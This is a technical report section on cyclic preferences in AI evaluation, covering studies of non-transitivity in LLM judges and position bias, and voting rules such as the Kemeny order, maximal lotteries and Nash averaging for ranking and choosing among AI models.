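A few datasets do contain many cycles among answers to the same prompt, but only because researchers put them there. For *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with four model answers each. GPT-4, not a person, had rated every answer for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. The researchers searched for sets of three answers in which, for example, A was rated higher than B for honesty, B higher than C for helpfulness, and C higher than A for truthfulness. They then recorded A over B, B over C and C over A as the preferences.

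The ratings put the answers in order on any one criterion. The cycle appears only because the criterion changes from pair to pair. The four resulting datasets have between 216 and 363 examples each, one for every prompt where switching criteria could produce a cycle. These numbers don't measure how often people have cyclic preferences, and there is no evidence that any rater switches criteria in this way.

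In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) built similar sets and added a fourth answer that beats the other three on every criterion they used. Both teams wanted to test whether new kinds of reward model can represent cycles, and artificial data suit that purpose. Both papers also cite Tversky's experiment to support the view that real human preferences are cyclic.

Zhang and colleagues give two further examples from UltraFeedback in which they say preferences form a cycle even though the criteria stay the same. For each comparison, they explain why "some evaluators" might prefer one answer to the other, but they report no votes. The ratings they print don't form a cycle. In the first example, the four ratings add up to 14 for A, 13 for B and 17 for C, and C is rated higher than B on three of the four criteria. In the second, B and C tie at 18 and A has 16. People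 might still disagree with those ratings and have cyclic preferences, but finding out would require asking them.

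## Language models as judges in place of people

Finding cycles among answers to the same prompt requires judging every pair, which is expensive with people. An *LLM judge*, a language model that reads two answers and picks the better one, is much cheaper, so most of the measured cycle rates are for LLM judges. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo compare the answers of 20 models to 805 instructions. It judged each of the 190 pairs of models four times on each instruction, making about 612,000 judgements in total. That is more than twice the number of human votes Arena had collected by January 2024. How much we can learn about people from such rates depends on what causes the cycles.

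### Near-ties and position bias

The instructions came from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that normally compares each model with one fixed baseline. For each comparison, Xu and colleagues recorded the probability the judge gave each answer. LLM judges often favour an answer because of its place in the prompt (*position bias*), so the researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

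They counted violations of transitivity in two ways. The stricter count includes only cycles. The looser count treats an average probability between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie and also includes cases such as A beating B, B beating C, and A tying with C. Each row below covers one set of three models.

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-4-Turbo, looser count | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, looser count |
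|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 0.2% | 4.0% | 1.1% | 21.4% |
| One clearly best, two close | 1.2% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 22.5% |
| Two close, one clearly worst | 1.0% | 4.0% | 1.9% | 22.9% |
| All three close | 2.9% | 8.5% | 2.0% | 20.9% |

Coin flips would produce a cycle 25% of the time, far more often than either judge does. But a low rate doesn't make a judge good, since one that always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle. GPT-3.5-Turbo reversed at least one of its three verdicts on more than 96% of instructions when the answers swapped places. Xu and colleagues suggest that, once this position bias averages out, other fixed biases determine its verdicts, such as favoring long answers.

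Nearly all of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles involved verdicts that depended on the order of the answers. With the three close models, it kept all its verdicts when the answers were swapped on 217 instructions, and only one of these had a cycle. The other 588 instructions had 22 cycles. If the order decides a verdict, the average of the two orders can be near one half, and a tiny difference then determines the winner. However, a judge is also more likely to be swayed by order when the answers are almost equally good, so these counts can't separate the effects of position bias and close quality.

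Changing the instructions to the judge helped little. A checklist of criteria left the number of cycles at 23. Asking the judge to reason before deciding made its verdicts less dependent on order, but the number of cycles rose to 47.

### Rankings that change with the baseline

Xu and colleagues found no majority cycles among the 20 models when they averaged over all the instructions. One cycle appeared when they kept a single judgement per pair and instruction, in a random order. Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B.

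The rankings still depended heavily on the baseline. The researchers used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn and ranked all the models by their win rate against it. Only 20% of the models held the same place in all 20 rankings, and two rankings put 61% of the models in the same place on average. Some of this variation may be noise, because a win rate measured on 805 instructions has a margin of error of up to 3.5 percentage points.

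A ranking can change with the baseline even without cycles. Policies B, C and D from the earlier example form no cycle. If D is the baseline, C ranks first, because C beats D 90% of the time and B beats D only 60% of the time. If C is the baseline, B ranks first.

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues compared every model with every other and fitted Bradley–Terry scores. They measured the resulting ranking's agreement with Arena's using the Spearman correlation, which is 100% for identical rankings. With a correction for answer length in both cases, comparing all pairs raised the correlation from 95.0% with the fixed baseline to 96.4%. The Kendall correlation rose from 82.1% to 86.3%, which means that the number of model pairs ranked in the opposite order to Arena's fell from 17 to 13 out of 190. The length correction mattered more. Without it, the Spearman correlation was 81.4% with the fixed baseline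 and 85.4% with all pairs.

When all pairs are compared, the scores no longer depend on one baseline, but they still depend on which models are in the pool. This also requires more comparisons. Xu and colleagues got nearly the same agreement by comparing each new model with only a few others, mostly ones with similar scores. With their method, the number of comparisons per new model grows with the logarithm of the number of models.

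### Other judges and small samples

Jahan and colleagues measured cycle rates for three judges on long answers to questions. All three are old by the standards of late 2026. The table also shows how often each judge agreed with the human preference, and how that agreement changed when the order of the answers was reversed.

| Judge | Cycle rate | Agreement with people | Change after swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
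| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 69.4% | +0.5 points |
| Llama-4-Scout | 12.2% | 68.4% | −1.7 points |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 15.3% | 68.3% | −2.0 points |

These rates leave out sets of three in which one answer won both of the first two comparisons. Coin flips would produce such sets a quarter of the time, so the comparable cycle rate for coin flips is 33%. Jahan and colleagues don't report how many sets they tested, so the precision of the rates is hard to judge. Gemini's cycle rate was three times GPT-4o's, but the two agreed with people about equally often, and the difference in agreement is within sampling error. The cycle rate is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge predicts human preferences.

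Liu, Chen and Yan (2026), in *Close and Sort*, found many more cycles in data assembled to test a ranking algorithm. They took ten judges' scores for 63 systems on the Arena-Hard benchmark, divided the systems into nine groups of seven with similar ability, and split 200 questions into 40 blocks of five. Each combination of a judge, a group and a block gave one table of majorities, and 1,249 of the 3,600 tables (34.7%) contained a cycle.

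The judges had scored each answer separately, so their scores rank the answers to any one question without cycles. The cycles can only come from combining results from questions on which the systems rank differently, as in Condorcet's paradox with questions in place of voters. Five questions are also a very small sample. A system that would win 55% of all questions would lose the majority of a random five 41% of the time, but the majority of a random 200 only about 7% of the time. So the 34.7% is mainly evidence about small tests of similar systems, and human judgements on five questions could easily produce many cycles too.

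### Do people find the same pairs difficult?

In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Max compare seven models' answers to each question. They found that 68% of the answers belonged to a *cyclic group*, in which a chain of wins or ties leads from each answer to every other. This share can be much higher than the share of sets of three answers that form a cycle. If a judge ranks seven answers consistently except that it prefers the last to the first, only 5 of the 35 sets of three form a cycle, but all seven answers belong to one cyclic group. Choosing each winner by coin flip would put 96% of answers in such groups. Ties also raise the share, and Yu and colleagues recorded a tie whenever the judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers.

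ELSPR is a method for cleaning the data used to train judges. It works as follows:

1. Find the cyclic groups among the answers to each question.
2. Rank the answers within each group by their number of wins.
3. Discard the verdicts that conflict with this ranking, which removes about a fifth of the data.

A small judge trained on the remaining verdicts put 50.5% of answers in cyclic groups, compared with 64.3% after training on all the data. Its agreement with people hardly changed, rising from 66.5% to 67.1%.

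For the published version, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people judge some of the same pairs. Agreement between annotators was 34.4% on the discarded data and 52.6% on the rest. The judge agreed with people on 51.2% of the discarded data and 80.6% of the rest. Cycles in the judge's verdicts are thus concentrated among pairs on which people also disagree. The human majorities on those pairs may be narrow, which would make human cycles more likely there. But the check compared verdicts on individual pairs, so it doesn't measure how often people's preferences form cycles.

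Yu and colleagues also describe how a judge could produce a cycle without any bias or noise. Suppose it prefers whichever answer is better on at least two of three criteria:

| | Rigour | Vividness | Richness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Answer B | Middle | Worst | Best |
| Answer C | Worst | Best | Middle |

A beats B on rigour and vividness, B beats C on rigour and richness, and C beats A on vividness and richness. A person who followed the same rule would produce the same cycle.

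### Several orderings in one model

A language model learns from text by millions of people with different views, so it may not have a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that a model draws on several rankings, each consistent, and that cycles appear when researchers pool its choices.

Researchers asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four areas: jokes, people to sacrifice in a car accident, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Each model judged every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four versions of the prompt. In nearly every case, the choices violated strong stochastic transitivity more than a single ranking with random noise could explain. This remained true when they analyzed each prompt and order separately. Strong stochastic transitivity can fail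 without a majority cycle, so the test doesn't count cycles.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five orderings. The model picks ordering k with probability w(k). It then either flips a coin, with probability α(k), or follows the Bradley–Terry formula with that ordering's scores s:

P(i over j) = sum over k of w(k) × [α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) / (1 + e^(s(k, j) − s(k, i)))].

In most cases, the mixture predicted the results for pairs left out of the fitting at least as well as a single ordering did. But having more than one ordering doesn't necessarily mean having more than one set of values. On city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in the main one, which looks like confusion about a fact.

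A mixture of several orderings also can't fully explain the choices. In nine of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture reduced to one ordering, or very nearly one, even though the choices had failed the test for a single noisy ranking.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence against this explanation. Between January and April 2026, the researchers asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. Each model took 12 tests, each covering all 21 pairs of seven violations. The researchers read the probability of each choice directly from the model, so the results contain no sampling noise. The majorities fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 tests, but a mixture of rankings could reproduce the probabilities in only 13. Chawla and colleagues' mixtures are a special case of those Wasson and colleagues tested.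 The two results are compatible, because a mixture can predict choices better than a single ranking without reproducing them exactly.

These tests are also the closest this report has to cycle rates for 2026 judges. In 24 of the 60 tests (40%), the majorities fitted no ranking. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best, failing 2 of its 12 tests. If a coin flip decided each pairing of the seven options, 99.8% of tests would fail. The rates may be higher than they would be for an ordinary judge because Wasson and colleagues tested each presentation order separately and ran the models without reasoning. When they averaged each model's probabilities over both orders and all six levels of severity, four of the five models each produced a consistent ranking. For three of those four, that ranking matched none of the model's individual tests.

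### What carries over to people

These percentages are not estimates for people, although some of the same causes affect human judges. People also have to choose between nearly equal answers and weigh criteria against each other, and pooling questions can create cycles whether people or models judge them. Position bias affects people too, but its strength in a human panel can't be inferred from its strength in an LLM judge.

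A low rate of cycles in a model judge's preferences doesn't show that cycles are rare in human preferences, because a judge that applies one consistent standard doesn't capture disagreement between people. Its preferences would contain no cycle even if users were evenly split among the three rankings in Condorcet's example.

Disagreement doesn't always lead to a cycle. Chawla and colleagues also fitted their mixture to human choices about whom to sacrifice. The main ordering, which protects children and pregnant women, accounted for 59% of the choices, and another, which protects doctors and executives, for 26%. If 59% of people followed the main ordering without error, they would decide every majority vote, so there would be no cycle.

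## Rules for choosing when no policy beats all the others

If one policy beats every other by majority, it is the Condorcet winner, and the developer can release it. When the majorities form a cycle, as they do among policies A, B and C, every choice goes against some majority, and the developer needs a rule for deciding which majority to overrule. Voting theorists have proposed dozens of rules. A *tournament solution* uses only which policy wins each pair. *Weighted tournament solutions*, by Fischer, Hudry and Niedermeier, covers rules that also use the size of each margin. All the rules below except ranking by average win rate pick the Condorcet winner if there is one, so those rules disagree only when there is no Condorcet winner.

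### Rules that use only who wins

The *top cycle*, or Smith set, is the smallest group whose members each beat every option outside the group. For the four policies, it contains A, B and C, since each beats D and no smaller group qualifies. A computer can find the top cycle in time proportional to the size of the table. But Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein note in *Tournament Solutions* that it tends to be large and can include an option that every rater ranks below the same alternative. Suppose three raters rank four answers in the orders PQRS, QRSP and RSPQ. P beats Q, Q beats R, R beats S and S beats P, so the top cycle contains all four answers, even though all three raters prefer R to S.

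The *uncovered set* avoids this problem. One option *covers* another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. S beats only P, and R beats both S and P, so R covers S. Removing every covered option leaves P, Q and R. Equivalently, an option is uncovered if, for each other option, it either beats that option or beats something that does. Policy A beats B and D, and B beats C, so A is uncovered. B and C are uncovered by the same reasoning. D beats none of the others, so it is excluded. Brandt and colleagues report that a tournament solution avoids unanimously inferior options only if it always chooses from the uncovered set. Finding the uncovered set takes about as long as multiplying two matrices, which is still fast.

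An option's *Copeland score* is the number of other options it beats by majority, and A, B and C tie on it. The score is easy to compute, but the winner can depend on options the rule rejects. Suppose W beats X and Y, X beats Y and Z, Y beats Z, and Z beats W. W and X tie for first place with two wins each. If the developer then discards Y and Z, W wins alone because it beats X. In *Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments*, Brandt (2008) says a rule has the *strong superset property* if removing rejected options never changes its choice. The top cycle has this property, but the uncovered set and the Copeland rule do not.

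The *bipartisan set* also has the strong superset property, and it always lies within the uncovered set. It is defined by a game in which two players each name a policy without knowing the other's choice, and the player whose policy wins the majority vote gains a point from the other. The best strategy is to choose at random with certain probabilities, and the bipartisan set consists of the policies that this strategy chooses with positive probability. For the four policies, the best probabilities are one third each for A, B and C, so the set is again those three. Standard methods for solving such games find the set quickly.

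All four rules fail to separate A, B and C because they use only the table of who beats whom and treat all names alike. If we rename A as B, B as C and C as A, that table stays the same, so any such rule must treat the three policies alike.

A rule that returns every serious candidate can seem to decide very little, but in a three-way cycle, majorities alone don't determine more than this. The concern is greater in larger cases, because the cyclic groups that Yu and colleagues found in an LLM judge's verdicts contained most of the answers, and the top cycle is the highest-ranked such group. The set may still be useful as a shortlist, which the developer can narrow by cost, safety tests or the margins.

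Collecting the comparisons usually takes more resources than the computation. *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (2016) proves that finding any of these sets for n options can require on the order of n² pairwise results, even if the evaluator can choose each pair after seeing the earlier results. Fifty policies form 1,225 pairs, and each pair needs enough votes to establish a winner.

### The Kemeny order

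The *Kemeny order*, which John Kemeny proposed in 1959, is the ranking that disagrees least with the comparisons. For each possible ranking, one adds up the margins of all the majorities it contradicts, and the Kemeny order has the smallest total. For the four policies, three rankings contradict only one majority each:

| Ranking | Majority it contradicts | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | C over A | 0.10 |
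| B, C, A, D | A over B | 0.20 |
| C, A, B, D | B over C | 0.40 |

The Kemeny order is therefore A, B, C, D, which contradicts the weakest majority in the cycle. The three rankings would tie if we counted the contradicted majorities instead of adding their margins.

A common variant adds up log-odds instead of margins. It finds the ranking most likely to agree with all six results if each pair is compared once more. That chance is 6.1% for A, B, C, D; 5.0% for B, C, A, D; and 3.2% for C, A, B, D, so the variant gives the same order here.

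Finding a Kemeny order is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every large table. Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues (2016) report in the *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* that it is NP-hard even with four voters. Twenty options have about 2.4 quintillion possible rankings, but dynamic programming, an exact method, needs only about 20 million steps to find a Kemeny order. The difficulty therefore hardly matters to a developer choosing among a dozen policies, but it does matter to someone ranking hundreds of answers to one prompt.

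### How CloseSort finds the order quickly

CloseSort, which Liu and colleagues introduced in *Close and Sort*, quickly finds the most likely ranking when a table's log-odds have *rank two*, even if the table contains cycles. Rank two means that the disc game of Bertrand and colleagues reproduces the log-odds exactly. The disc game gives each option two numbers, u and v, and sets the log-odds of i over j to u(i)·v(j) − v(i)·u(j). The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which v is 1 for every option and u is its score.

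CloseSort treats each option's two numbers as an arrow on a flat map, pointing u units to the right and v units up. It then takes three steps:

1. Add a *closing arrow*, which leads back to the starting point after all the other arrows have been laid end to end.
2. Sort all the arrows by direction, going anticlockwise.
3. Start just after the closing arrow and read off the options in order.

Any table with three options has rank two, so the method works for A, B and C. (The full table with D does not have rank two, but D loses to all the others and so comes last anyway.) One suitable set of arrows is:

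| Arrow | u | v | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing arrow | 0.205 | 1.090 | 79° |
| A | 0 | 1 | 90° |
| B | −0.405 | 0 | 180° |
| C | 0.201 | −2.090 | 275° |

Going anticlockwise from the closing arrow gives A, B, C.

The arrows and the closing arrow form a closed polygon when laid end to end in the order of a ranking. Twice the polygon's area, with any clockwise part counted as negative, equals the sum of the log-odds of each option over every option ranked below it. The most likely ranking has the largest sum, so its polygon has the largest area. The area is largest when the sides are sorted by direction, so CloseSort needs only about n log n steps to find this ranking once it has the arrows.

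Applying the log-odds formula to each pair of neighbouring arrows, including the closing arrow, gives a smallest value of 0.205. The best ranking, A, B, C, is therefore e^0.205 = 1.23 times as likely as the runner-up, B, C, A.

Real tables rarely have exactly rank two, so Liu and colleagues first replace a table with its closest rank-two approximation. If the approximation's absolute errors, summed over all pairs, are less than the smallest value for neighbouring arrows, the ranking is still the best one for the original table. They tested this on the 3,600 small tables of LLM-judge verdicts described earlier, where the approximation captured 89% of the squared log-odds. In tables with cycles, CloseSort's rankings fell short of the optimum by 5.5% of the total log-odds on average, compared with 9.9% for ranking by average log-odds. In tables without cycles, the Copeland rule did better than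 CloseSort.

An exact search would have been easy with seven systems per table, but CloseSort's speed advantage grows with the number of options. For 18 options whose arrows were already known, CloseSort took 52 millionths of a second and dynamic programming took 0.44 seconds. CloseSort therefore suits large sets of answers for which a trained model supplies the two numbers. It does not work directly if some pairs have no comparisons.

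### Maximal lotteries

A *maximal lottery* assigns probabilities to the options instead of choosing one. Its defining property is that no other option or mix of options beats it on average. With M for the table of margins, a lottery p is maximal if

p·M·q ≥ 0 for every lottery q,

where p·M·q is the average margin when one option is drawn from p and another from q. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied it in detail in 1984. The definition is that of the bipartisan set's game, with the margins as the points at stake.

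John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that a maximal lottery always exists, and a standard technique called linear programming finds one quickly. According to Brandl and colleagues, there is almost always only one. If one option beats all the others by majority, it gets probability 1.

For policies, a lottery has a natural meaning. A policy already draws its answers at random, so drawing one of several policies and then an answer from it is itself a policy. Suppose the developer uses A with probability a, B with probability b and C with probability c. The mix then has these margins:

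- against A: −0.20b + 0.10c
- against B: 0.20a − 0.40c
- against C: −0.10a + 0.40b

None of them may be negative. Weighting them by a, b and c gives the mix's margin against itself, which is zero, so if all three probabilities are positive, each margin must be exactly zero. Then c = 2b and a = 2c = 4b. Since the probabilities add up to 1, A gets 4/7, B gets 1/7 and C gets 2/7. The mix can be checked against each policy in turn:

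| Opponent | Calculation | Margin | Win rate of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 × (−0.20) + 2/7 × 0.10 | 0 | 50% |
| B | 4/7 × 0.20 + 2/7 × (−0.40) | 0 | 50% |
| C | 4/7 × (−0.10) + 1/7 × 0.40 | 0 | 50% |
| D | 4/7 × 0.20 + 1/7 × 0.20 + 2/7 × 0.80 | 0.37 | 69% |

Each policy wins less than half the time against its strongest rival. A wins 45% of the time against C, B wins 40% against A, and C wins 30% against B.

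Each policy's probability in the lottery is proportional to the margin between the other two, so it does not measure how good the policy is. B gets the lowest probability because A and C are nearly tied. If B's win rate over C rose from 70% to 80%, B's probability would fall from 14% to 11%, because less of B would be needed to keep C from beating the lottery. A's probability would rise from 57% to 67%.

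Here is what each rule makes of the same four policies:

| Rule | Information used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top cycle, uncovered set, bipartisan set | Who wins | A, B and C |
| Copeland score | Who wins | A, B and C tie |
| Kemeny order | Margins | A first |
| Maximal lottery | Margins | A 4/7, B 1/7, C 2/7 |
| Average win rate against all the others | Margins | C first |
| Average win rate after dropping D | Margins | B first |

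Any of the three policies can therefore come first, depending on the rule and on whether D is in the table. More data would not resolve this, because these win rates contain no sampling error. The developer has to choose a rule for other reasons, ideally before seeing the results.

### Copies of an option

One reason to prefer a rule is *clone invariance*, which means that adding an exact copy of a policy does not change how the other policies are rated. Average win rates violate this, as the earlier example with a second copy of B showed.

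The Kemeny order violates it too. If the developer adds two more copies of C, the ranking that puts A first contradicts three majorities for C over A, with a total margin of 0.30. A ranking with B first, then the three copies of C, then A contradicts only the majority for A over B, with a margin of 0.20. A therefore drops from first place to just above D, although nobody's preferences have changed.

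With a maximal lottery, A keeps its 4/7 and B its 1/7, and the copies of C share the remaining 2/7. Maximal lotteries also meet a stronger condition, *composition-consistency*, which applies to variants that have the same results against every other option, even if one variant beats another. Such variants divide their joint share as they would if they were the only options. For example, if a new version of B has the same results as B against every other option but beats B, it takes B's entire 1/7.

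### Separate groups of raters

*Population consistency* concerns what happens when a developer pools two groups of raters. If both groups would choose the same option or lottery on their own, the combined group should choose it as well. Otherwise the result could depend on whether the developer analyses, say, English and Spanish speakers separately or together. The Kemeny winner can fail this test, as in the following example with two groups of equal size:

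| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 60% | 36% | 48% |
| Y over Z | 80% | 34% | 57% |
| Z over X | 55% | 34% | 44.5% |
| Kemeny order | X, Y, Z | X, Z, Y | Y, X, Z |

Each group puts X first, but together they put Y first, because Y beats both others in the pooled votes. In 1978 Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved that every non-random rule that always picks the Condorcet winner has this problem. Choosing by average win rate avoids it but sometimes fails to pick the Condorcet winner.

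Maximal lotteries avoid it without that drawback. The combined group's margins are a weighted average of the two groups' margins, so a lottery with no negative margin against any rival in either group has none in the combined group. In the example, the two groups have different maximal lotteries, so the condition does not apply.

### The theorem that singles out maximal lotteries

Brandl and colleagues prove that no non-random rule is both population-consistent and clone-invariant. Among rules that may return lotteries, only the one that returns the maximal lotteries is both population-consistent and composition-consistent. It is also the only one that is population-consistent and clone-invariant and picks the Condorcet winner whenever one exists.

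The theorem also assumes milder conditions. For example, a small change in the votes must not change the result from one clear answer to a completely different one, and the rule must nearly always return a single lottery. The proof starts with two options, where the conditions force the rule to follow the majority. For more options, Brandl and colleagues suppose that some rule meets the conditions but returns a lottery that is not maximal. They show that this rule would have to return two different lotteries for a range of similar votes, which contradicts the assumption that it nearly always returns one.

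Each condition is necessary. *Random dictatorship*, which picks a rater at random and uses that rater's favourite, is population-consistent and clone-invariant but can fail to choose a Condorcet winner. Cubing the margins before computing the lottery keeps clone invariance but loses population consistency. Cubing would also change the probabilities for A, B and C to 88%, 1% and 11%, so the exact probabilities depend heavily on using the uncubed margins.

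*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) compares nine voting rules. Of these, only maximal lotteries are population-consistent, unaffected by clones and certain to pick a Condorcet winner when one exists. The theorem is a strong argument for maximal lotteries if a developer wants all these properties. A developer who never pools separate groups of raters could reasonably use *ranked pairs*, the rule OpenAssistant used to merge its rankings. It is also unaffected by clones and certain to pick a Condorcet winner when one exists, and it gives a definite order, which for the four policies is A, B, C, D.

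### Objections to lotteries

Choosing an AI policy by lottery may seem odd, and Brandl and colleagues concede that lotteries would be highly controversial in important elections. They consider lotteries better suited to decisions that recur often, such as which song an internet radio station plays next, because each option then gets its share over time. A chatbot that handles millions of conversations a day is a similar case, and its developer could give each policy a fixed share of them. A company that publishes a single model for others to download draws only once, and users who dislike risk may prefer a definite choice.

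The lottery also randomises only if there is no Condorcet winner, and usually over a small number of options. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with up to 30 options and several models of voters' preferences, in which the lottery gave positive probability to fewer than four options on average. Among the four policies, A alone has a worst win rate of 45%, and randomising raises it to 50%. A developer might well decide that a gain of five percentage points does not justify running three systems.

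A more serious objection is that maximal lotteries don't account for how much people care, because the margins they use measure only how many people prefer one option to another. Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer A's answers to B's, while the other 40% find A's answers useless. A's win rate is the same as if everyone cared equally. Halpern and colleagues explain that win rates alone cannot reliably identify the option with the highest average benefit, even when there are only two options.

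This problem affects every rule that uses only win rates, and maximal lotteries handle it best by one measure. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Gölz and others that assumes each answer benefits each person by an amount between 0 and 1. It also assumes that each person provides one comparison, following the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in benefit multiplied by a number η. A larger η means fewer mistakes. The *distortion* of a rule is the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit that any choice could achieve to the average benefit of the rule's choice.

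For large η, the distortion of a maximal lottery is at most about η/2, and no rule that uses such comparisons can guarantee less. Always choosing the answer with the highest Bradley–Terry score has a distortion of at least about η. Even so, if η is 20, the lottery might achieve only about a tenth of the possible benefit. To do much better, a developer would need more information, such as several comparisons from each person or the time people take to decide.

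Finally, clone invariance covers only exact copies, but developers usually have slightly different versions of a model. Halpern and colleagues warn that adding a near-copy can change a maximal lottery, however similar the two versions are. Suppose X beats Y with 51% of the vote, so the lottery selects X with probability 1. The developer then adds a variant of X that beats X with 51% but loses to Y by the same margin. The three options now form a cycle with equal margins, so Y's probability rises from zero to one third.

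Such jumps happen only when majorities are nearly tied, so people lose little on average whichever option they get. When the margins are large compared with the differences between versions, the lottery's probabilities change much less. For example, a developer might add a new version of A that beats A with 51% of the vote and does one percentage point better than A against both B and C. The new version then takes all of A's 57% share, while B's share falls from 14% to 11% and C's rises from 29% to 31%.

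## Evaluation methods from games and voting, tried on AI systems

Researchers have tried several of these rules on game-playing programs and language models. The resulting rankings sometimes differ from Elo's, but seldom because the best systems form a cycle. More often, the methods weight tasks differently, ignore repeated prompts or handle uneven data better.

### Why games came first

Balduzzi and colleagues point out that once a program has trained far beyond human level by playing itself, researchers can only test it properly against other programs. Cycles can make ratings from such matches misleading. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program mostly plays rock, and each new version trains to beat the one before. The second version will mostly play paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. If each version plays only its predecessor, the ratings keep rising, although the fourth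 version is no better than the first.

Games also make cycles easy to confirm, because the rules determine the winner and a researcher can run thousands of matches between any two programs. The two AlphaGo versions and Zen form one such cycle. Lanctot and colleagues cite violations of transitivity in records of human chess.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues' alternative to Elo, Nash averaging, uses the same two-player game as a maximal lottery, but with log-odds in place of margins as the payoffs. The method has two steps:

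1. Find the *equilibrium*, a probability mix of programs that no other mix beats on average. If there are several, take the one that spreads the probability most evenly.
2. Rate each program by its average log-odds against this mix.

For policies A, B, C and D, the equilibrium has almost the same probabilities as the maximal lottery: 58% for A, 14% for B and 28% for C. A, B and C all get a rating of 0, and D gets −0.91. Policies with positive probability in the equilibrium always get the same rating, so the method treats a cycle at the top as a tie and leaves the choice to the user.

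A tiny change in the results can make the ratings jump. In an example adapted from Balduzzi and colleagues, X beats Y 82% of the time, Y beats Z 82% of the time, and X and Z are almost even. If Z wins slightly more than half of its games against X, the three form a cycle and all get a rating of 0. If X wins slightly more than half, X is the Condorcet winner, and Y's rating falls to −1.5.

A second version of Nash averaging rates programs on tasks. It sets up a game in which one side picks a program and the other picks the tasks on which it will do worst. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to the scores of 20 players, mostly learning programs but including one human, on 54 Atari video games. Earlier comparisons had suggested that the best programs were better than people, but under Nash averaging the human tied with them for first place. The human rose because of the weights this method gives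 the games. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the collection has many games that suit the programs and few that test specifically human skills.

Those weights can be extreme. Lanctot and colleagues ran the method on eight Atari programs, then added a human and a player that acts at random:

| | Eight programs | With the human and the random player |
|---|---|---|
| Tied for first | Rainbow, A3C, distributional DQN, dueling DQN | Rainbow, A3C, distributional DQN, human |
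| Weights on the games | Assault 36%, Boxing 29%, Breakout 26%, Venture 9% | Montezuma's Revenge 40%, Breakout 39%, Gopher 17%, Asterix 3% |

Only four of the 54 games affected the ratings, and adding the two players changed three of those four. On AgentBench, a set of eight practical tasks for language models, the equilibrium similarly put 87% of the weight on web shopping, the only task on which GPT-4 did not come first. GPT-4 then tied with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo.

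Such a rating describes how well a system does when an opponent chooses the tasks. That may suit a security test, but a company choosing a model for everyday office work has no such opponent. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes control of the weights away from the user, who may have good reasons to prefer different ones.

### Tasks as voters

Lanctot and colleagues proposed *Voting as Evaluation* as an alternative. Each task counts as a voter that ranks the systems by their scores, and a voting rule combines the rankings. An evaluator can give an important task more votes. Unlike Nash averaging, the method doesn't require scores on a common scale. On raw Atari scores, Nash averaging would put all its weight on the skiing game, only because that game's scores are large negative numbers. The drawback of using rankings is that a narrow win on a task counts as much as a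 wide one.

Elo and all nine voting rules ranked Rainbow first among the eight Atari programs, even though each of the 54 games produced a different ranking. Rainbow was also the Condorcet winner. Only A3C's place relative to the other programs changed from one voting rule to another.

AgentBench gave a similar result for 25 language models. GPT-4 was the Condorcet winner and came first under every rule. To rank the rest, Lanctot and colleagues computed a maximal lottery, removed the models in it, and repeated this with the remaining models. Each of the first six rounds had a single winner. In the seventh, two weaker models, ChatGLM and Google's text-bison-001, shared nearly all the probability. The ranking took 17 rounds, so some later rounds must also have had several winners. With only eight tasks, two models can easily win four tasks each, so a round with several winners may reflect a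 tie rather than a cycle.

### Soft Condorcet Optimization

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, keep one score per system but fit the scores differently. Write N(a over b) for the number of comparisons in which a beat b. The method looks for the scores s that minimise

sum over all a and b of N(a over b) / (1 + e^(s(a) − s(b))).

When two scores are far apart, a comparison adds almost 0 to the total if it agrees with them and almost 1 if it contradicts them. The total is therefore roughly the number of comparisons that contradict the ranking, which the Kemeny order minimises. The Bradley–Terry penalty for a contradicted comparison, by contrast, grows without limit as the gap widens.

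In an example with five votes, two voters rank three systems A, B, C, and the other three rank them C, A, B. C beats each rival by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. But A beats B in all five votes, which gives A an average win rate of 70% against C's 60%. Elo ranks A first, while Soft Condorcet Optimization ranks C first.

It always does so if it finds the best scores. For a Condorcet winner c and any rival b, the two terms for that pair add up to

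N(b over c) + [N(c over b) − N(b over c)] / (1 + e^(s(c) − s(b))).

The bracket is positive because c beats b, so raising c's score always lowers the total. The best score for c is therefore the highest one allowed.

Finding the best scores is harder, because a search can get stuck at scores that no small change improves. The researchers tried the method on 12,680 sets of rankings from PrefLib, a public archive of elections, sports results and similar data. When a set had a Condorcet winner, the method put it first in 92% to 100% of cases with up to 500 options, and in 56% of cases with more than 500.

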